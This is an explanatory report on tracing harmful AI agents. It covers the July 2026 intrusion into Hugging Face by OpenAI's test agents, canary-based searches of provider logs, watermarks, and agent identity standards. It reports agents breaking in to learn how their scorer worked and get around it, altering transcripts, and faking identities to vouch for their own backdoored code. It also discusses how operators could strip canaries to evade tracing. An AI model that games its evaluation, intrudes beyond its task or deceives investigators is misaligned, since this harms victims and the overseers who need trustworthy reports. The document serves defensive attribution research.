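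If there was one intrusion, Hugging Face had perhaps an 80% chance of coming across the staging account. If there were two, the chance was perhaps 2%, which is still well above zero because the account's credential had leaked and anyone could have used it. The likelihood ratio for the staging account is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40.

If there was one intrusion, there was perhaps a 90% chance that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found. If there were two intrusions, the chance was perhaps 3%, since Hugging Face was also replacing other credentials as a precaution. The likelihood ratio for the credentials alone is 0.90 / 0.03 = 30.

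Multiplying the two figures would overstate the case for a common source, because OpenAI found the credentials inside the staging account. The product is 1,200, which would give odds of 1,200 to 19, or a probability of about 98%. But suppose that two unrelated intruders had both used this account, and that the one who broke into Hugging Face had left the stolen credentials there. OpenAI's staff would have found them while looking for traces of their own agents, and Hugging Face would already have replaced them. Once both investigations have turned up the account, the match between the credentials is no longer surprising, even if there were two intruders.

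The investigators therefore need the probability of the second match *given* the first. If that probability is still 90% for one intrusion but as high as 60% for two, the credentials add a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. Together, the two clues have a combined ratio of 40 × 1.5 = 60.

The hostname could add much stronger evidence of a single intrusion, because a separate intruder would have had little reason to contact OpenAI's package store. If Hugging Face found the hostname in its own server logs, the chance of that finding might be 50% with one intrusion and 0.5% with two, a ratio of 100.

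| Evidence so far | Ratio added | Odds of one intrusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | none | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Same staging account | 40 | 40 to 19 | 68% |
| Two credentials already replaced | 1.5 | 60 to 19 | 76% |
| Hostname in Hugging Face's server logs | 100 | 6,000 to 19 | 99.7% |

The order makes no difference if the calculation is done properly. Starting with the credentials gives a ratio of 30. The staging account then multiplies it by only 2, and the product is again 60.

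An investigator who receives a list of matching clues should ask where each one came from before counting it. The agents had also stored material about the package store in the staging account. If Hugging Face had read the hostname in one of those files, a second intruder's use of the account could explain this match too. With a ratio of, say, 2 instead of 100, the final probability would be 86%.

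Nobody had to rely on this kind of calculation for long, because OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which recorded them attacking Hugging Face. The matches mattered mainly because they showed OpenAI's investigators where to look. If the operator had refused to look or had kept no logs, the matches might have been the only evidence.

### False and altered evidence

So far the misleading evidence has been accidental. The agents used a stranger's account because it was available. In a *false flag*, an intruder deliberately plants evidence that points to someone else. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained hidden data that matched tools associated with North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the data, because it did not fit the program around it. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military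 intelligence with the attack.

Agents probably make false flags easier to stage. Analysts have often used the language of code comments or an intruder's working hours as clues to where a human group is based. An agent can write comments in fluent Korean or Russian on request and work whatever hours its operator chooses. These clues were never conclusive, and for agents they should probably count for very little unless supported by evidence that is harder to fake.

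Agents can produce misleading evidence without being told to. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented identities and used a second account to vouch for its own work, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). In the July case, METR found that agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though every alteration it saw was small.

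Genuine evidence can also mislead when one group of agents reuses what another left behind. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model in a different test found a stolen *signing key*, the secret a system uses to issue access tokens, and code for using it. Agents involved in the earlier activity had left both in a readable part of the package store. The new agents used them to regain administrator access. Anyone comparing keys and code would have wrongly concluded that the July 13 intruders had returned.

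The best protection is a record that the suspect could not have changed. The logs that Hugging Face recovered from the agents' outside base don't meet this standard, since the agents had full control of that machine. Matching those logs against its own therefore let Hugging Face test whether the agents' logs were accurate, as well as connect the activity recorded in the two sets. The catalogue of dead drops is also valuable as independent evidence, because an outside firm had copied the files as part of its ordinary monitoring.

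### What the agents wanted

Both companies now agree that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They have found it harder to settle why.

Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. The evidence is the only customer content they reached, which was in five datasets. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* preserves an early version of the timeline, which describes those datasets as containing challenge solutions for ExploitGym and CyberGym, another security benchmark. In the later version that Schneier on Security quotes, Hugging Face claims only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection with the two benchmarks.

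OpenAI similarly writes that the agents thought Hugging Face might host solutions or other material relevant to their tasks, and Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they were looking for systems that might contain answers. But Help Net Security, citing a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, notes that the solutions they extracted were partial and belonged to CyberGym, while the agents were being tested on ExploitGym.

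METR's reading of the transcripts gives a reason to doubt that the agents mainly wanted answers. In an ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a *flag*, a piece of data that proves it got in. Within hours of opening their message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. One of them checked the method against a real flag.

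The agents hesitated to use it because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR concludes that hundreds of agents broke into another company mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could get around this check. METR also understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

An agent looking for answers and an agent looking for scoring code would behave in nearly the same way, as seen from outside. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded a private 16-megabyte CyberGym archive and later a 731-megabyte file. Either kind of agent would want such files. If both are equally likely to download them, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the downloads don't help distinguish the motives, even if they are strong evidence that the agents committed the theft.

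The agents' restraint is somewhat more informative. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud services was a simulated run, which reports what a command would do without carrying it out. This is good evidence against sabotage, but it does less to distinguish cheating from spying, because a spy would also avoid breaking things.

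METR's conclusion is probably the better supported, because METR had the agents' written reasoning, the only evidence that could distinguish between motives that lead to the same actions. But the reasoning came from hundreds of agents, and AI tools read most of it. Some agents may well have been looking for answers while others studied the scorer, in which case the group had no single motive.

The operator's intent is a separate matter. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, while the agents were trying to get a passing score. In his post on the timeline, Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. An appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction because he had meant to get into other people's computers,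 even if he had not meant to damage them. Under that ruling, a prosecutor would probably have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and showing that the agents set out to do so would not be enough.

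## Finding the responsible account in a model provider's logs

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face could not tell whose model had written the commands it recovered. The rival's technician in the bicycle shop example has the same problem. A model provider's logs could lead her to the shop's account, but she can't tell the provider which *session* (the set of calls from one agent's run) to open.

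Chocron and colleagues propose finding an agent's session by placing a canary (a recognisable signal) in content the agent will read. An agent normally passes what it reads to its model, so the canary ends up in the provider's logs, where the provider can search for it.

### The steps of the protocol

The protocol has five parties: the agent, its operator, the model provider, the victim and an *authority*. The authority is an organisation, such as a police force or a company, that the provider has registered in advance. Only an authority can request a search, which limits the provider's workload and makes the system harder to abuse.

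Suppose the technician reports the flood of requests to a national cybersecurity agency that acts as the authority.

1. The agency makes up a product code that exists nowhere else, and the technician puts it on the pedal page. Her server records that one of the forty addresses fetched the page at 02:14:07.
2. The agency sends the code and the time to every model provider that takes part, so it doesn't have to guess which one runs the model.
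3. Each provider searches the text that went into its models around that time. It can ignore any session that was not active in those few minutes.
4. If a provider finds matching sessions, it ranks them by how well they match and gives its abuse team a short list to review. The team can warn the shop's owner itself, or give the agency the account details if the law allows.

The technician knows where to put the code because the agents keep returning to the same page. An agent that talks to people is even easier to reach. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent used a second account to vouch for its own work, and a student named Sinan Can Demir spotted malware in its code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he argued with both accounts without realising that an agent was behind them. The agent was reading the thread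 to reply, so a distinctive phrase in one of his comments would probably have reached the model provider's logs.

An agent that picks its own targets is harder to reach. The authority has to predict where the agent will go next and leave canaries there, with an alarm that records when the agent reads them. Chocron and colleagues describe this method but have not fully tested it.

### Exact strings and patterns of meaning

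The product code is a *lexical canary*, an exact string that the provider can search its logs for. A long random string will almost never appear in an unrelated session by chance, so one should be enough to find the account if the operator isn't trying to hide.

An operator trying to hide may run a program that rewrites incoming text before the model sees it, which could remove the string. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use *semantic canaries*, patterns of meaning or style that a trained classifier can recognise in different wordings. For example, someone chatting with a scam agent might keep asking rhetorical questions, or a web page might read like a charity's site.

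Both kinds work best when the agent needs the content that carries them. An agent that has broken into a server has to read filenames to find its way around, so a program that strips out every unusual filename will also cripple the agent.

A single semantic canary is weak evidence, because many ordinary pages read like a charity's. The authority therefore picks *k* signals at random from a longer list and keeps its choice secret from the operator. A session counts as a match only if the provider finds at least *m* of the *k* signals. The list for the revised web and cyber tests has 28 signals, which allows 98,280 sets of five.

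An invented example shows what the choice of *m* does. Suppose the authority plants five signals, the classifier has a 90% chance of recognising each one in the right session, and it has a 10% chance of "finding" each one in an unrelated session. If the signals are independent, the results are:

| Signals required (m) | Right session matches | Unrelated session matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | over 99.9% | 41% |
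| 2 of 5 | over 99.9% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

A threshold of three matches out of five looks like a good compromise here. But real signals are not independent. A page that reads like a charity's is also more likely than most to read like a religious group's, so unrelated sessions will reach three matches more often than the table shows.

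### How well it worked in tests

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of agent. A language model wrote the conversations. The web pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and the first version of the study used 10,000 of them. For the cyber tests, the researchers built 15 small websites with security flaws and had an agent try to break into them. With five canaries per session, they report the following recovery rates (the share of marked sessions found) and false-positive rates (the share of unmarked sessions that matched anyway):

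| Agent | Test material | Recovery | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 180,000 marked and 180,000 unmarked conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web | Pages from Common Crawl | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber | About 28 marked and 150 unmarked sessions | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The cyber figures are much less certain than the conversation figures. A recovery rate of 96.4% would correspond to 27 successes out of 28, and with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The researchers also disclose that they chose the classifier's sensitivity for the cyber tests after seeing how each setting performed. That choice probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data.

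False positives on web pages are a bigger problem than they first seemed. The first version of the study, which used signals mostly about page layout, reported almost none when at least two of five canaries had to match. The rate is now 10.6%, perhaps because the revised signals are mostly about what a site is for, and many innocent pages belong to shops and hobby clubs.

In the conversation tests, marked and unmarked sessions had the same number of turns. The cyber tests did not control for length, which seems to matter a lot because a longer text offers more chances for an accidental match. In the first version, the researchers put 20 canaries into 12-turn chats and 40-turn forum threads. For the chats, a threshold of seven matches found nearly every marked session with about 1% false positives. For the threads, they had to raise the threshold to about 13 to keep the same false-positive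 rate, and they found only about 73% of marked sessions. The July agents' transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so false positives could be far more common for agents like those than in any of these tests.

### What rewriting does to the results

Rewriting can make the method much less reliable. In the worst case Chocron and colleagues report, it cut recovery in conversations to 19.2%. Adding canaries improves recovery. Against a rewriting program that had the full list of possible signals but not the authority's selection, a rule requiring two out of three canaries found 20% of the marked conversations, while a rule requiring two out of nine found 92%. However, an innocent session is also more likely to satisfy the two-out-of-nine rule by chance. In the cyber tests, recovery against a program with the same information was 64.7% under a rule of two out of three and 84.4% under a rule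 of five out of seven.

The researchers argue that rewriting also hurts the operator, because it removes information the agent needs. Their strongest evidence comes from cyber tests with exact strings. When a program tried to remove the canaries, the agent's success rate fell from 51% (23 of 45 attempts) to 9% (4 of 45).

The evidence for semantic canaries is weaker. With five canaries planted, the agent succeeded in six of 28 sessions (about 21%) when nothing was rewritten and in seven (25%) when the rewriting program knew the list of signals, so rewriting did not visibly reduce the agent's success. It did reduce success with other numbers of canaries, but those results can't be compared directly with the recovery rates for five.

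The agent in the cyber tests also ran on a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5-9B. A more capable model might rewrite text with less damage, or cope better with damaged text. The first version of the study claimed that the defender can drive the probability of attribution "arbitrarily close to one" while the operator makes an unacceptable sacrifice. The results so far don't support a claim that strong, but they suggest that hiding from the protocol sometimes requires a large sacrifice in the agent's performance, especially if the canaries are in material the agent has to read.

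### Ten thousand sessions at once

A false-positive rate of 1.5% can produce many false matches, because a provider has to test every session in the search window. Suppose 10,000 sessions are active and one is the right one. At the rates from the conversation tests, the right session has a 96.4% chance of matching, and about 150 other sessions will match too (9,999 × 0.015). If the provider picked one of the matches at random, it would have less than a 1% chance of picking the right one.

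This is the *base-rate problem*. The match is good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.964 / 0.015, or about 64. But before the search, the odds that any particular session was the right one were only 1 to 9,999.

The authority can repeat the process with fresh canaries and keep only the sessions that match every time. If the rounds are independent, the numbers improve quickly:

| Rounds | Innocent sessions left | Right session still on the list | Share of matches that are right |
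|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 92.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 89.6% | 96% |

Each extra round also adds a chance of missing the right session. At the web tests' false-positive rate of 10.6%, about 1,060 innocent sessions would match in the first round, and about 12 would remain after the third.

The rounds may not be independent. If an innocent agent matched because it was working on a charity's website, it will probably match again when the authority uses similar signals. Suppose 30% of the innocent sessions that matched once match a second time. Then 45 would remain after the second round, compared with two if the rounds were independent. The authority can reduce this overlap by using a different kind of signal each time.

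Ranking the sessions by how many signals they match also helps, since a session with all five is a better candidate than one with three. For a careless operator like the bicycle shop, the authority can use a long random string that would almost never appear in an innocent session.

Searching for exact strings is probably manageable. Providers already store text as tokens, and the researchers found that searching tokens took about half as long as searching characters. But they timed it on at most 13,000 sessions, and they expect a large provider to have millions running at once. With a million sessions and the same 1.5% rate, the first round would match 15,000 innocent sessions.

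### Watermarks and fingerprints

A *watermark* is a hidden statistical pattern that the provider puts in a model's text, for example by making the model slightly favour certain words. A *model fingerprint* is a set of habits or built-in responses that reveals which model produced an answer. Both can show that a text came from a particular model, but every customer who uses that model may produce text with the same watermark or fingerprint, so neither identifies the shop's account.

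Watermarks also require investigators to have enough of the model's output to examine. The technician has hardly any, because the shop's agents sent page requests to her server rather than prose. A canary is placed in the text that an agent reads, so it can reach the provider's logs even if the agent never writes anything in public.

Simple watermarks can at best show which model produced a text, but Chocron and colleagues go too far in saying this of all watermarking. A *multi-bit watermark* carries a short message, which can be a customer number. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes how to give each user a separate ID that still works if a limited number of users combine their texts to confuse the detector. Longer texts can be traced to a user, but short ones can only be identified as written by a model.

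Multi-bit watermarks need longer texts, which seriously limits their use for tracing agents. *Look It Up* (2026) notes that researchers mostly test them on passages of about 200 tokens, although product reviews and social media posts are often much shorter. Changes to the text also often made the watermark's message hard to recover in the experiments in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), which advises against relying on such watermarks alone.

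Giving each customer a separate watermark key also creates a base-rate problem, because the provider has to check a text against every key. With 10,000 keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each, an unwatermarked text would match about 100 customers. *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks* (2026) finds that assigning a text to the correct key gets harder as the number of candidates grows.

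Newer methods put the mark in an agent's actions instead of its text. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) hides a code in the agent's choices over many steps. In tests, the method still identified the right owner after several kinds of change to the logs, but severe damage destroyed the evidence. If the owner reused a session identifier, a forger could make someone else's actions look like the owner's. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) also tries to identify an agent from its actions and describes reliability in changing conditions as an open question. These methods require someone to mark the agent beforehand, and a hostile operator has little reason to cooperate. Identifiers issued in advance by a provider or other body have the same limitation.

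Fingerprints of agent products may be more useful in practice. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with human users and found that they differed in how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Its classifier detected all seven agents, while a commercial bot detector from Cloudflare detected only one. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) adds features of the network connection and web requests, and repeats each agent's task 30 times to find consistent patterns. If such a fingerprint pointed to one company's browsing agent, the technician would know which provider to ask first, though she still wouldn't know that the bicycle shop was responsible.

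Security companies also use canaries to catch and stop AI intruders without tracing them. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes decoys, such as fake cloud keys, that raise an alarm when an agent uses them. The security company Tracebit added text to its decoys to trigger a model's own safety rules. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026), agents achieved at least one attack goal in 91% of runs without these decoys and 15% of runs with them. Neither kind of decoy identifies an account, but the alarm gives the precise time the agent read something, which a provider needs to narrow its search.

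### From one session to a group

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on single sessions. They acknowledge that tracing a campaign across several agents or accounts would require combining many separate results. Two ways of doing this seem possible, but both are inferences from how canaries work, and the study tested neither.

The simpler method is to look for accounts with many matching sessions. If the shop's account has 40 active sessions and the false-positive rate is 1.5%, the provider should expect 0.6 accidental matches. Thirty matches would be very strong evidence that the account's agents were involved. The provider would have to allow for account size, because a software company with 20,000 sessions would have about 300 accidental matches. An operator could also spread the group over forty accounts, so that each had just one match.

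The second way is to follow a canary from one session to another. The technician could give each visiting address a different random code as its canary. If the code she gave to the seventh address turned up in all forty sessions, the agents must have a way of passing text to each other. In the shop's case, that would be the shared spreadsheet. The time when the code appeared in each session would show which instance had read it first.

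In July, a unique string in one of Hugging Face's files might have revealed the agents' message board in the same way. If one agent had read the file and posted the string, it would have appeared in the logs of agents that had never opened the file. Finding a long random string there would have been strong evidence of contact. The method would fail if agents passed on only summaries, or if the group used models from several providers and those providers didn't compare results.

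*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) gives some indirect support for the idea. It addresses a different problem, finding the faulty agent within a single system after a failure. On a measure that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations, investigators scored 29.7% with the system's ordinary logs and 95.5% with records of which agent had used which result. A provider's ordinary logs may have the same gap, since they show what each session read but not which other agent that material came from.

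### Privacy and trust

A system that can trace harmful agents can also trace harmless ones. For example, a government could put a canary in a banned newsletter and ask providers for every account whose agent read it. Even a legitimate search goes through the text of thousands of customers who have nothing to do with the case.

In Chocron and colleagues' protocol, the provider accepts requests only from registered authorities with a legitimate reason to ask, checks who sent them and keeps a record for auditors. It reviews each match before it reveals a name or takes action, and it can warn the operator without telling the authority who the operator is. The protocol doesn't require people to register their agents or constantly reveal their identity. A watermark with a customer number is more intrusive in that respect, because it marks everything the customer's model writes. *QuantileMark* (2026)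 argues that the harm is limited if only the provider can read the number, but *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* warns that users may be unable to find out what their text contains or who can decode it.

The review step matters because a match can point to the wrong person. With 150 innocent matches in a first round, automatic suspensions would do serious harm. *PURA* (2026) likewise cautions against punishing anyone on the basis of watermark detection alone. Even a correct match may lead to another victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an attack agent built to run on strangers' AI services or stolen keys, so the account in the logs would belong to the victim of the theft. The provider could still stop the calls by cancelling the key, but it would not have found the attacker. If the operator runs the model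 on its own hardware, there is no provider to ask.

Other protections depend on trust. The protocol assumes that the provider searches honestly and doesn't warn the operator about an investigation. Chocron and colleagues expect reputation and the law to keep the provider honest, but if it reports no match, outsiders have no technical way to check that it really searched. Providers and governments also have to decide who qualifies as an authority, and a bad choice would undermine the other safeguards.

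If Hugging Face had been able to use this protocol in July, an authority would have had to ask OpenAI to search for its own agents, and the authority would have had to rely on OpenAI's answer.

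## Identifying agents before anything goes wrong

A canary search starts only after an agent has caused trouble. If the agent carried identification from its first request, the victim might not need the search. An *agent identifier* is a string that uniquely identifies an agent and lets people look up information about it, much as a number plate does for a car.

### What an investigator needs to learn

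When her site is down at three in the morning, the rival's technician needs to know which instance sent the requests, who operates it, on whose authority it was acting, and whom she can contact to stop it. A car's number plate gives only some of the equivalent information. It can be traced to the registered keeper, but it doesn't show who was driving or whether the keeper had agreed to the trip.

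If a shop owner pays a contractor to run price checks with AI agents, the contractor is the operator, but the agents act under the shop's authority. The best contact during an incident might be the model provider's abuse team, which is more likely to be available than either of them. Investigators still have to trace the agents to a person or a company, because nobody can sue or fine an agent. When Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

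*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving every AI instance an ID made up of a unique identifier and some attached information. This information could include a description of the AI system, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. For groups of agents, the links between parents and children matter most. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent starts sub-agents through several AI companies, and each sub-agent makes scam phone calls. The telephone service stores every caller's ID, so investigators can follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably identify them by tracing network addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

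It isn't always obvious what counts as one instance. Under one proposed scheme, a chat that the user closes and reopens keeps its ID, while two continuations of the same chat get separate IDs linked to their common ancestor. A user can break that link by copying the old text into a new chat.

### Identifying, authenticating and authorising

Programs that visit websites usually send their name in a short text called the User-Agent string. The shop could write "BikeShopPriceBot/7" there to identify the seventh instance, but anyone else could write the same thing. *Authentication* means proving that an identifier belongs to whoever presents it, usually by signing a message with a secret key. *Authorisation* means deciding what the authenticated party may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates the two and adds auditability, which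 lets people check later that nobody has altered the claims.

Authentication fails when the rival's server accepts the shop's string from an impostor, and authorisation fails when the genuine seventh instance places an order although it was only supposed to read prices. An agent that passes both checks can still take a site down with permitted requests.

An ID system also has to stop people from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues note that encrypted connections already prevent tampering in transit and that a digital signature exposes an ID forged in someone else's name. Reusing a genuine ID is harder to prevent, because the system has to tie the ID to each of the agent's outputs.

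### One request, step by step

Suppose the bicycle shop has a trade account with a wholesaler that shows prices only to registered customers. The shop's main agent uses forty sub-agents to check the catalogue every night. The steps below combine the tokens that South and colleagues propose with two existing standards. SPIFFE gives running programs their own identities, and OAuth token exchange lets a program swap one access token for another.

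1. The owner logs in with an *identity provider*, a company that vouches for who she is, as Google does when people use a Google account to log in elsewhere. She registers the main agent with the provider.
2. She signs a *delegation token* that lets the main agent read prices and order up to $200 of parts until 06:00. It refers to her own identity token and the agent's, so nobody can use it for another agent.
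3. The main agent starts its seventh sub-agent on a rented machine. An identity service checks which program is running there, then gives the new instance its own secret key and a certificate that expires in an hour. This is a *per-instance credential*.
4. The main agent exchanges its authority for a narrower token made out to instance 7, which can read pedal prices for ten minutes and order nothing. The token lists the owner as the person whose authority is in use, instance 7 as the current actor, and the main agent as the previous one.
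5. Instance 7 asks the wholesaler for the price of a pedal. It sends the token and signs the request with its own key.
6. The wholesaler's server checks the signature to confirm that instance 7 sent the request. It then checks the chain from the owner to instance 7, confirms that the token covers pedal prices, and sends the price.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a widely used login standard, requires services to validate the whole delegation chain and check that no agent passes on more permission than it has. Ordinary token exchange is weaker because the receiving service can see the list of earlier actors but has to trust that the issuer checked them.

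The owner could also have told instance 7 in plain language not to order anything. South and colleagues consider such instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard, because a model may misread them or follow a malicious web page instead. With the narrower token, the wholesaler's ordinary software rejects the order whatever the model does.

If the technician at the wholesaler later asks what happened, each party has part of the answer:

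| Log | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Identity provider | The owner's login, the main agent's registration, each token exchange |
| Identity service | Which program on which machine received instance 7's certificate |
| Wholesaler | The time, the request, instance 7, the main agent, the owner's account |
| Model provider | The shop's account and session, plus instance 7's identifier if the shop sends it with each call |

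If the shop had given its agents the owner's login token, the wholesaler's log would contain only the owner's name. *AI Identity* (2026) explains why operators give agents a person's token. OAuth, the usual system for letting one program use another's data, was built around a person who is present to give consent and a single step from one program to one service. Agents often work after the person has left and call several services in a row, so operators reuse the person's token or use broad keys with few limits. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes the alternative as delegation, where a token names both the person and the agent.

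Separate credentials also let people stop part of the group. If instance 7 starts flooding the wholesaler with requests, the wholesaler can block its identifier, and the identity service can refuse to renew the instance's certificate. The other thirty-nine keep working. If the main agent is at fault, the owner can cancel its delegation. The issuer then grants no new tokens, and all forty sub-agents lose access within ten minutes, while a separate bookkeeping agent keeps working.

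The ten-minute limit matters because, under the token exchange standard, services decide access based on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. The wholesaler would therefore keep accepting instance 7's token after the owner had cut off the main agent. An instance that loses access also keeps running and can use any other credential it has found, and a main agent that still has its authority can start a new instance, instance 41.

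### How much a shared credential hides

Suppose 1,206 instances, about as many as used the July message board, share one credential. Any of them could have taken a given action in the log. Information theorists measure this uncertainty in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. If all the instances are equally likely, the uncertainty is

log₂ 1,206 ≈ 10.2 bits.

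With per-instance credentials it is log₂ 1, or zero, as long as no instance has passed its key to another.

Other records can recover some of the lost information. If a network address narrows the action down to 40 instances, 5.3 bits of uncertainty remain. Knowing that some instances are busier than others also helps. If one instance took half of all the actions and the rest split the other half equally, the uncertainty would be about 6.1 bits. But if the busy instance was not responsible, the investigator would still have 1,205 suspects.

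The uncertainty applies to each action separately, so it totals about 20.5 bits for two unrelated actions. The log wouldn't show whether the same instance took both. Hugging Face had the same problem in July.

### Which parts exist

Most of this is available within one company. Since 2022, SPIFFE has had "graduated" status, the highest maturity level given by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software. But operators often give every copy of a program the same SPIFFE identity, because for ordinary software it rarely matters which copy did the work. Forty price checkers set up that way would again be indistinguishable in the log.

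The rival's website is a different problem because the shop has no account there and no prior agreement with the rival. For visits like this, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on signed web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a protocol in which an agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request with the matching secret key and includes the address, so the website can fetch the public keys and check the signature.

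A valid signature proves only that someone holding one of the published keys signed the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission. The signature lets a website recognise a returning visitor and block it by name if necessary.

A signature often identifies a whole platform. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a category of "signed agents" that mostly work for individual users, where the platform hosting the agent signs the requests. The technician would know from the signature which company to call, but that company would still have to work out which customer was responsible. Knowing which company to call would still have helped Hugging Face in July.

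A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let agents publish a card with their identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation for software and AI agents.

| Scheme | What it establishes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Which program is running | In production use |
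| OAuth token exchange | Who is acting for whom | IETF standard, 2020 |
| Signed web requests (Meunier and Major) | Which published key signed a request | Working-group draft, September 2026 |
| Signature agent card | What an agent's provider claims about it | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Instance IDs (Chan and colleagues) | Which instance acted, and its relatives | Research proposal, 2024 |
| Delegation tokens (South and colleagues) | Which person authorised which agent | Research proposal, 2025 |
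| OIDC-A | The whole chain of delegation | Proposal, 2025 |
| NIST's work on agent identity | Nothing yet | Concept paper, February 2026 |

The best figures on adoption come from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents. Only seven published a stable User-Agent string and a list of network addresses that websites could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Use of these identification methods may have grown since then, but the survey covered well-known commercial products, whose makers have reputations to protect. Agents built for crime are presumably less likely to identify themselves.

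### Would identifiers make harm traceable?

The case for agent identifiers is roughly this:

1. Agents carry identifiers.
2. Services demand an identifier before they let an agent do anything risky.
3. Issuers verify who operates each agent.
4. So when an agent causes harm, someone can trace it to its operator.

The survey shows that most prominent agents don't yet carry an identifier that a website can verify. Supporters of identifiers would reply that agents will carry them once services require it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) expect customers to prefer services that can name a responsible person, much as identity checks on drivers reassure people who use ride-hailing apps. Websites also have growing reasons to care who is visiting. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), over half of internet traffic is now non-human,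 although that includes many ordinary crawlers.

A service can demand identification from an agent only if it can tell that the visitor is an agent. Browser Use, one of the products in the survey, advertises that its agent can get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Most web requests have no signature, so a website learns nothing about a visitor from a missing one, as Meunier and Major warn. The practical alternative is to require identification for an action, whoever takes it. A bank can do this for every large transfer, but a shop that required identification to view a product would lose customers.

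Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments. In their 2024 paper, they single out large financial transactions and services that contact people, and suggest that agents without an ID should still get access, perhaps at a slower rate. This seems sensible, but those two categories leave out much of what agents do. For example, the flood of requests for the pedal page didn't involve money or messages to anyone.

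**Small operators.** A large company can verify its agents and maintain their keys cheaply. The bicycle shop would have to authorise its agents separately with every supplier, which South and colleagues compare to logging in to one service after another when setting up a new email program. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home might find no issuer willing to vouch for it, and be locked out or forced to use a big provider. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues certificates to websites automatically. It runs cheaply because it checks only that the applicant controls the web address, not who the applicant is. An equivalent for agents would help small operators get identifiers but would do little to verify who those operators are.

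**Careless issuers.** Thorough checks cost money, and an issuer whose customers are the parties it checks has a reason to skimp on them. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which certified websites' privacy policies and often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, apparently because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified. An agent registry without independent audits could fail in the same way.

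**Sybil attacks.** One operator can also pose as many operators. Chan and colleagues mention a US fraud case about a man who used fake accounts to stream computer-generated music and collect millions of dollars. The same trick works on any limit set per identifier. If the wholesaler allows 100 requests an hour per identifier, the bicycle shop can make 4,000 an hour by registering forty instances. A limit per operator would hold the shop to 100, but only if the issuer knows that all forty instances belong to it.

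A determined operator would register ten shell companies, or buy ten people's identities, and get 1,000 requests an hour. Higher fees would make this more expensive, but they would deter honest newcomers first. At $20 per verified operator, ten false identities cost $200, which is trivial for a profitable fraud. Raising the fee to $2,000 would bring that to $20,000, but hardly any hobbyist would pay $2,000 to be verified. Checks on legal identity distinguish fraudulent operators from honest ones better than fees do, though they require people to reveal more about themselves.

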